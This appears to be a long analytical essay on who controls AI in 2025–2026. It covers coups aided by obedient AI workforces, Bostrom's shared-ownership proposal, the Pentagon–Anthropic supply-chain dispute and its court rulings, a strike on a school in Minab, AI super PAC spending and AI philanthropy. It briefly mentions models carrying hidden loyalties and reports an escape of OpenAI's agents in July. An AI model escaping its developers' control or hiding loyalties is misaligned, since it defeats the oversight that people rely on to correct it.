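A made-up example shows how much replacing officials with obedient machines might matter. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, any of whom could block it, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that they all obey is 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent. If obedient machines replace 90 of them, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or 60 percent. In reality, one refusal seldom stops an order, people are more willing to refuse when others do, and machines that are copies of one model would all refuse or all obey.

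This is also the best reply to Aschenbrenner's trust in the constitution. American checks and balances have held for two centuries partly because people carried out judges' rulings and Congress's laws. Nobody knows how well they would work if the president commanded an AI workforce that could not resign.

The danger of a coup remains if AI stays in private hands. *AI-enabled coups* counts the leaders of frontier AI projects among the most likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials. Rival companies protect the public only while their capabilities are roughly equal, which may not last. Developers could train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, and outside inspectors could search the models for hidden loyalties. Both measures would be useful under public or private ownership, but a state project would have to let in inspectors it did not employ.

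### Bostrom's widely owned companies

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that their ownership be spread as widely as possible. People and governments anywhere could buy shares. The host government, most likely the American one, would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies, and the companies would strengthen their own governance. Countries could add international agreements where feasible. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or an improved form of it, and says he does not hold it with great conviction.

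Much of the appeal of open global investment is that it requires no new institution. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that Bostrom considers the model robust because people have long tested property rights in practice. A foreign government with a large stake in an American AI company would share in its success, so it would have less reason to sabotage the company or start a rival.

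But if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, an equal stake for every person on earth would cost about $250 each, more than many families could spare. Rich people and rich countries would buy most of the shares, and the people who had bought none would need them most if AI later replaced a lot of human work.

Wide ownership would spread profit more evenly than control. By Olson's argument about large groups, a million small shareholders would have little reason to study how a company tests its models, so managers and a few large investors would make most of the decisions. Small shareholders would also want returns, and having many of them would not make a company more willing to lose a race. Bostrom relies on government rules for that, so any flaws in the rules would also be flaws in the model.

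Its greatest weakness may be that it relies on the host government's promise. Foreign shareholders cannot vote in American elections, and the government might break its word if it came to see AI as a matter of survival. In February 2026 the American government threatened to force one of these companies to supply its model on terms the company had refused.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

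The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of their dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding that it should.

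That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

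On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, using a power that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the second implied that the military needed a model from a company that the first treated as a security risk.

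Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

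Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. Its supporters included 149 former judges, Dean Ball, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

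In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that, once the military had installed a model, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see what soldiers asked it. The government did not rebut this evidence. The Pentagon then said that its real worry was a future version that Anthropic had secretly tampered with. Lin noted that the military tests each new version before using it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests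 would miss such tampering.

The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the second law, a 2018 act on procurement. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI supplier "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

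Henderson's reading seems better, because a saboteur hides their intentions, whereas Anthropic had put its limits in a contract. But the majority's practical worry is reasonable, since a commander needs to know in advance what a tool will do.

Both rulings stood in November. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but it cannot make every military contractor cut all ties with Anthropic, and other agencies cannot ban Claude on the basis of Trump's order. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the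 executive in three major cases since 2018.

By September, without waiting for a final answer, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth made the government's case in his announcement, saying the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no such power over Amodei. Michael also said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to phone for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage terms, but even an offer to grant exceptions by phone would worry an officer under fire.

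The argument is stronger when the limits are ones that Anthropic's supporters would dislike. For example, a supplier might forbid the government to use its model in tax investigations or to enforce environmental law. If the three or four companies with the best models all adopted the same rule, they would be making national policy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying a critical system while reserving control over its lawful uses.

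Anthropic's defenders can answer that the company did not overrule the government, which kept all its powers and was free to buy from another supplier, as it soon did. A developer may also know something about its product that the customer does not. If a manufacturer says that its brakes are unsafe above a certain speed, the customer should want to hear it. A government that punishes such warnings will get fewer of them, and AI employees and trade associations told the California court that they feared this effect.

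The demand for "all lawful uses" is broader than it sounds, because the officials who want to use the model also employ the lawyers who first decide what is lawful, often in secret. Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, cover the uses that matter most in a coup. Mass surveillance can find a ruler's opponents, and autonomous weapons can replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot those opponents. The limits are therefore worth having, but they are a weak protection because they exist only in a contract, Anthropic cannot see whether the Pentagon obeys them, and a rival that doesn't impose them can take the business.

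The fairest division would let the government choose its suppliers and let a company refuse terms, without either punishing the other in their other dealings. Lin's ruling comes close to this, since it leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude. Using the Defense Production Act to remove safeguards would be much harder to justify, because it would force the company to supply a product for uses it believed unsafe. Congress could settle the larger question by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. These would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, so the limits would not depend on executives refusing the government's demands.

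### The school in Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. It is a short test of whether the state answers for its own use of AI. The American military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps identify targets. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

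Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if Maven correctly processed an old record that listed the building as something else, but outsiders cannot tell whether that happened. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His not knowing is consistent with the evidence in California that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts.

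People could have checked a thousand targets a day, even though that is one every 86 seconds. Giving each target an hour of one person's attention would take about 42 people on duty around the clock, and the Pentagon could certainly have found them. An investigation should establish whether it did, and what they were shown.

As with the June order, the government does well on only one of the four questions about power, removal. Nobody could reverse the mistake once the missile had struck, and the families it harmed have no vote in the United States. The Pentagon had still not publicly disclosed its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. Without them, American voters cannot tell whether to blame the software, the old intelligence or the officers who approved the strike.

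## 2025–2026: private money in the politics of AI rules

Before the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026, AI founders, investors and employees spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence the results. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network of committees wanted light regulation of AI, and a rival network wanted strict safety rules. Together they spent more than $20 million on a single Democratic primary in Manhattan, about three times what the Future of Life Institute awarded to 37 research teams in 2015.

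### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation, launched in August 2025. Its funding of more than $100 million came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It wants one national rulebook that would override state laws. Its supporters argue that regulation protects established companies and helps China, according to *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups involved (Gage, 2026). Following a different AI law in every state would be a heavier burden for a start-up than for OpenAI.

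Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and giving money to allies in both parties.

Filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees American campaign finance, confirm part of the money. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March lists a single contribution, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, split equally between its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The committee ended March with $51.1 million. It bought no election advertising in those months but gave $10 million to other political committees, presumably its own Democratic and Republican arms. If so, adding up the receipts of every committee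 in the network would count that $10 million twice.

The larger totals are harder to confirm. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The newsletter Citation Needed counted $75.1 million in the network's four committees in the first half of the year. Pledges may explain some of the gap, and some of the money may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

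Leading the Future received no donations from July to September 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew his offer of a second $25 million, partly because OpenAI's employees revolted. It was the second time in three years that OpenAI's staff had helped reverse a decision by one of its leaders. A man who works for Conway said Conway regretted donating. Transformer, where Hashim and Irwin write, was covering a revolt that its own reporting had reportedly helped provoke.

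### Who pays for the safety side

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. It consists of a non-profit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for candidates of either party. Public First Action told Axios in June that it had raised about $80 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

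Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, slightly more in total than Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to Redwood. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes the February gift as money for a group backing candidates.

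Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose a non-profit has $20 million from other donors and plans to split it evenly between education and elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education alone, the non-profit can move all its other money into elections without breaking the company's condition. Anthropic's condition therefore restricts how its own dollars are spent, but the gift may still increase election spending. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money, which carries no such restriction in Sledge's account.

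Other committees on this side have different donors. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for one called You Can Push Back. Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and a related non-profit. Tomorrow Together relies on Democratic donors. Gage calls the last two populists, whose complaint is more about who controls AI than about the technology itself.

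Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have also given directly to campaigns. These gifts are much smaller because the law limits each one, but the candidate can decide how to use the money. A super PAC must spend its money without consulting the candidate, and some of that money goes to staff salaries, as Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* points out.

Gage, using Transformer's count of FEC filings up to 6 November, reports that the safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million for or against candidates and the industry's committees spent $27.9 million. Curi had reported $48 million for the safety side three weeks earlier, but that figure includes individual donors. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, based on a separate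 tracker run by Molly White, who writes Citation Needed. The trackers evidently include different committees.

Olson's theory of groups implies that the industry should have outspent the public. The safety side spent more than one and a half times as much as the industry side, but much of its money came from one frontier company, its employees and a few rich individuals rather than the general public. Like the industry side, these donors are a small group with a lot at stake.

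Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he joined in because he had watched crypto money influence most candidates' positions in 2024. He did not want politicians to feel unable to speak about AI for fear that a rich committee would attack them. This is a fair defence of private money on the safety side, but such donations also mean that candidates on both sides now depend on rich supporters.

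### Where both sides spent

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, was the industry's most prominent target. He ran in the June primary for Manhattan's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. Sledge's count of the two networks' combined spending on the race is slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

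The table lists the contests in which the two sides opposed each other. The results and sums are from Stan, Gage and White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Contest | Industry side | Safety and populist side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| North Carolina 1st, November | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
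| Montana 1st, November | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Opposed Flint | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th, November | Backed Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Backed Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |

Each side got the result it wanted in two of the four contests. Republican candidates lost all three November contests, whichever side had backed them.

The industry gained little from defeating Bores. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The AI committees became more cautious after that primary. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats, including $200,000 for Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

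The network spent more supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than it did on any other candidate in a competitive November race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, White counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money, and Gage found $3.2 million in FEC records three days after the vote. At least $2.5 million came from a new committee, Building the Future. On 1 December, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still listed no donors to the committee because the tracker's data on receipts ended on 30 September, before the committee had raised any money.

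The Democrats backed by Public First won in November, including Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together did better, since every candidate they opposed in the general election lost.

### Why winning does not show that the money worked

Political committees can improve their record by choosing easy races. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 contests in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Such a committee may still gain something from backing safe winners, because they know who supported them.

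The populist committees picked harder races, but in a year that strongly favored them. Gage reports their record as 11 for 11, but both lists include Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so they had ten different targets. Nine were Republicans, and Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night. If each of the ten already had a 90 percent chance of losing, and the races were independent, there would be a 35 percent chance that all ten would lose even if the committees spent nothing. A national swing raises that chance because it affects every race at once.

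The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the swing does not explain his defeat. But he might have lost for local reasons, and one race is not enough to tell.

Money also tends to go to candidates who already look strong. Donors who are good at picking likely winners will have a high success rate even if their advertisements persuade nobody. When both sides spend, the effects may cancel out, so a result like Bores's defeat cannot show how either side would have done alone.

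A losing campaign is equally weak evidence that money has no effect, since the loser might have done worse without it. But these losses show that money could not guarantee a result. The crypto industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he beat Husted. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a candidate Musk backed in Texas also lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

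Political money can also influence legislators before anyone votes. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and a count of election wins would not include that decision. Another might be emboldened by the $15 million spent to help Bores. Leading the Future's threat was probably most effective before Public First showed that it would respond.

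### What the polls measure

Many Americans were worried about AI that autumn. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 percent of respondents had fears or concerns about AI's growth. In a Politico poll reported the same month, 63 percent thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

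These answers cover a wide range of opinions. People who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and at 90 percent might both choose "at least a moderate risk". The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so it counted a voter angry about an electricity bill the same as one who fears a rogue model.

None of the three figures measures who people think should control AI. Fearing a technology, wanting rules for it and trusting the people who would write those rules are different attitudes. A voter who wants strict rules might distrust both the companies and an administration that ordered a model offline without publishing its reasons. A pollster would count that voter as a supporter of regulation, even if the voter opposed giving a president the power to issue such orders. To find out, pollsters would need to ask separately about companies, federal agencies, courts and Congress.

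Local votes on data centres are better evidence about support for local control. In November, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures. They were willing to restrict AI companies when they could decide for their own towns, but the votes are little evidence of whether they would trust Washington to decide what a model may do.

### The charge that donors manufacture fear

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising President Trump on AI, argued instead that the public's distrust had been manufactured, according to Fortune (2025). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a small group of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She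 estimated that these donors had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy giving by far the most.

In September 2026 the administration also campaigned against effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many AI safety researchers and donors come from the movement. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael called the movement's ideology dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics saw the campaign as a distraction from the public's growing concern.

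Weiss-Blatt's larger funding map reaches $2.879 billion. That total includes projected spending and transfers between organisations, so it doesn't measure what donors have already paid to frighten people. Suppose a donor gives $100 million to a fund, which passes $60 million to an institute, which grants $10 million to researchers. Adding the three payments gives $170 million, although the donor gave only $100 million. If the donor also plans to give another $100 million next year, the total becomes $270 million.

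Including planned spending can make a large difference to totals of this size. Coefficient Giving's planned commitments for 2026 alone equal about a third of the map's total. Funding research on a risk is also different from funding publicity about it. The Redwood grant would belong in any count of spending on existential risk, but it paid for research.

Even a perfect count would not show that the money caused the fear. People were also reacting to events, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, and Altman and Amodei gave loud warnings in September. Many voters objected to data centres because of electricity bills, water use and air pollution, concerns unrelated to extinction. If money could readily create public opinion about AI, Leading the Future's $100 million should have made the industry more popular.

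Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are right that a few donors fund a large share of the organisations that warn about AI, and readers should know this when one of those organisations publishes a study. The donors may well have helped bring the risk of extinction from AI to Washington's attention sooner. But a warning can be correct whoever paid for it, and checking it means examining the evidence.

### The charge that fear serves the companies

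Other critics think AI companies benefit from the fear. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a system in which these companies commission evaluations, safety groups interpret the alarming results, and philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover them. The foundation says the resulting fear increases demand for evaluators, and that investors in the laboratories also support the institutions that assess them. Tallinn does have interests on both sides, as an investor and a donor. But much of the foundation's other evidence concerns people's earlier jobs and affiliations, which only weakly suggests that they are working together.

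A simpler, commercial version of the argument is that a company advertises its model's capability when it warns about the model's dangerous abilities, and that a law requiring expensive tests would hurt smaller rivals. White told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). If Congress required tests that Anthropic already runs, the law could make AI safer and also help Anthropic, because Anthropic would pay little extra while a less careful competitor would have to add the tests.

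The argument about smaller rivals does not fit the existing state laws very well, because most start-ups are too small for the main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Not all the leading companies' executives act as though safety rules would help them, since Brockman paid for the campaign against strict ones. Anthropic's position has also caused it problems, because Hegseth and Michael, who attacked effective altruism, had already tried to cut the company off from military work.

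## 2026: AI fortunes as a source of safety funding

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at $1.27 trillion. Two of the people the listing made richer, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were already among the main funders of AI safety work.

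Forbes put Tallinn's stake at $18.3 billion after the listing. He has given more than $140 million to safety and related causes, which is less than 1 percent of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because for most of the time he was giving, the shares were worth far less and were hard to sell, but it shows roughly how much more he could give now. A tenth of his stake would about equal the $1.85 billion that the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026.

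### Why Tallinn bought the shares

Tallinn has said he invested in companies whose work frightens him to have a say in what they did and to take the place of investors who cared less about safety. The notes to a 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, describe the first aim as having "a seat at the table" at organisations that might take too much risk. Faisal reports that Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind.

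Taking another investor's place works only while a company wants a limited amount of money. If Tallinn had stayed out of Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021, somebody else might have owned those shares and pressed harder for quick profits. But Anthropic kept raising money. FTX invested $500 million the following year, four times the size of the round Tallinn had led, and Sam Bankman-Fried was presumably not the kind of investor Tallinn had hoped for. The November listing raised about 650 times as much as the 2021 round and was open to anyone who wanted to buy.

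The argument also depends on what would have happened without him. If other investors were ready to pay in 2021, Tallinn's money did little to speed Anthropic up, and he gained a voice in the company and a very large profit. If they were not, he helped start another competitor in a race he considered dangerous. He could still argue that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and makes them more careful. That may be true, but it is the old argument for backing a safer builder and has nothing to do with displacing other investors.

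Most of the evidence suggests that investors like Tallinn have little useful influence. He wants companies to stop training new models, but Anthropic has not stopped. Moskovitz could attend Anthropic's board meetings as an observer but could not vote. On the day of the listing, the New York Times reported that he had repeatedly posted his worry that the company was advancing too quickly for society to control (quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, 2026).

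Mark Levine, New York City's elected comptroller, represented a much smaller holding and had no more success. He oversees public pension funds worth more than $325 billion, of which about $7 million was indirectly invested in Anthropic. He wrote to Dario Amodei on 14 October asking Anthropic to pause the listing, but the company went ahead five weeks later. Levine argued that a company calling for slower AI development should be equally cautious about selling its shares, according to *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

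Early investors in a small company may still affect its rules through unrecorded conversations, and Anthropic might have been less careful without Tallinn and Moskovitz. But on the largest question, how fast to go, two of its earliest backers are now complaining in public.

The investment also gave Tallinn, who worries about AI, enough money to fund the whole safety field for years if he chooses to. That may turn out to matter more than either of his reasons for investing.

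### "That process needs to stop"

In early December 2026, Tallinn told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people did not keep control of AI. He said AI was improving exponentially because it was helping to build more AI, and "that process needs to stop". Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026) gives the fullest account of his reasoning.

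Tallinn's claim that governments have done too little is more convincing than his claim that none has understood the danger. He accepts that they are becoming more aware of the risks, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, evidently sees some danger, since he has warned that AI is approaching a critical threshold. He plans to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to press for international standards requiring developers to disclose risks, as Kitson reports in *Skype co-founder agrees that unregulated AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But these standards would still let every company continue training, so his plan falls far short of what Tallinn wants.

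Tallinn praised the Trump administration's decision to block one of Anthropic's most advanced models. It's to his credit that he praised an order that hurt a company he partly owns. But the June order controlled who could use a finished model, and Anthropic could have trained a stronger one throughout the 18 days the order lasted. To halt training, a government would have to know what was happening inside data centres, which is much harder to see than a product on sale.

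Any halt would also need a definition of what it covers. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a raw model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that a later stage of training adds abilities this measure misses. A cap on the measure alone would push companies to do more of that later training, which he thinks may be the riskier kind. Tallinn's complete halt would not need such a measure, but officials would still have to decide whether adjusting a model already on sale counts as training. If it does not, companies would have a strong reason to label as much of their work as possible an adjustment.

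Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, answered that billionaires may not "have all the wisdom in the world". He is right, and this would be a good reply to a billionaire who wanted to make the decision himself. Tallinn's fortune shows that he chose good investments, but it is no evidence about the chance of extinction. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who are also very rich and know the industry well, have spent money to keep regulation of it light.

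But Tallinn was asking governments to decide. If he lacks wisdom, ministers have more reason to form their own view, and the experts at Britain's AI Security Institute could help them. Reynolds could have said what those experts think of Tallinn's forecast. In *Who’ll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?*, Methven (2026) thought Reynolds's performance in that Sunday's interviews was unfortunate for everyone else, because politics rather than engineering will determine whether AI turns out well.

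The BBC noted that some critics suspect the largest developers of asking for rules to protect their lead. That suspicion fits a company that wants mild rules better than a shareholder like Tallinn, who wants training to stop. A moratorium like his could protect Anthropic's lead for a while, because the company would keep selling its present models without paying to train new ones, and no newcomer could overtake it. But investors value Anthropic at $1.27 trillion because they expect it to grow, so a halt would probably cost Tallinn billions of dollars.

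### What the $40 billion a year assumes

Other people's AI fortunes are also much larger than anything the safety field has had before. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, says they could add "$40-ish billion dollars a year" to American philanthropy, in Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). This would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but still a modest addition to total American giving, which was $617.2 billion in 2025 according to Fore's *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (2026).

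The figure comes from a model in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), an essay published in May. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, started with the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent of OpenAI, then worth about $220 billion. She added the shares that Anthropic's founders and employees were likely to give away, which brought the total to $370 billion. She assumed that the owners would spend 10 percent of it a year, or $37 billion, which Berger rounds up.

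In a July public conversation with the Stanford theorist Rob Reich, Berger said both inputs are highly uncertain. Asterisk, a magazine that receives money from Coefficient Giving, published the conversation as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich doubted the spending rate most. He said that in earlier waves of American wealth, even the rich gave away only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. Private foundations must pay out 5 percent. The table shows yearly spending at each of these rates for three sizes of fortune.

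| Charitable assets | 1.5 percent a year | 5 percent a year | 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| $400 billion | $6 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| $800 billion | $12 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |

Berger's $40 billion is one result in a range from $3 billion to $80 billion. Since May, the estimate of the assets has come to look low. OpenAI was seeking money in the autumn at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and 26 percent of that would be $364 billion, nearly as much as Ransohoff's entire total. The spending rate remains a guess, because most of these donors have only just become able to sell any of their assets or still can't.

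Reich also gave a reason the rate might exceed 10 percent. Many of the new donors expect AI to make the world enormously richer within ten or twenty years. If they are right, money will do less good afterwards, so they should spend most of it before then. A donor who spends a tenth of what remains each year would spend half in about six and a half years, assuming the shares don't rise. Putting a fortune into a permanent foundation is inconsistent with predicting that AI will transform everything by 2035.

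### Who has promised what

Anthropic's seven co-founders promised in January to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Amodei's stated reason was the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as Fortune reported, rather than a shortage of safety research. Each founder was worth an estimated $3.7 billion at the time. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) reports that the October share filing showed each of them holding about 240 million shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* gives their worth by the time of the listing. The value of the pledge therefore grew from about $21 billion to $112 billion in ten months, and it would shrink if the share price fell.

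The value of Anthropic's own pledge of 5 percent of its shares varies in the same way. 凤凰网 valued it at $48 billion, based on the company's May valuation. At the closing price on the first day of trading, it was worth about $64 billion, well below the $100 billion VandeHei and Allen calculated from a valuation of $2 trillion.

| Source | What it consists of | Rough value | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
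| Anthropic | 5 percent of its shares, for a public benefit fund | $64 billion | Social harms from AI, such as job losses |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80 percent of their wealth | $112 billion | Each founder decides |
| Anthropic's employees | Individual gifts, which the company matches | Unknown, out of more than $270 billion in staff equity | Each employee decides |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26 percent of OpenAI, which it already owns | $220 billion in May | Several, including disease and resilience to AI |
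| Elon Musk | A promise of SpaceX shares | Unknown | Children |
| Sam Altman's proposal | 5 percent of OpenAI, for the US government | $70 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation | A public share in the profits |

Very little of this money is clearly for safety. Anthropic has considered using its fund to pay people who lose their jobs to AI, which might be a good thing but would not make a model less dangerous. Musk's shares would help children, and Reich mentioned a similar gift by the computer maker Michael Dell, who committed $6 billion to children's savings accounts. Altman's proposal, which is not charity, would give the Treasury an income that Congress could spend on inspectors or on anything else. It would also give the government a reason to want OpenAI's profits to grow.

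Employees also give to causes other than safety. Fore reported that in July a group of AI workers gave $40 million to improve the lives of farm animals after hearing a popular technology podcast. That is slightly more than Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research. Still, many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). They will probably give a larger share to safety than most rich people do.

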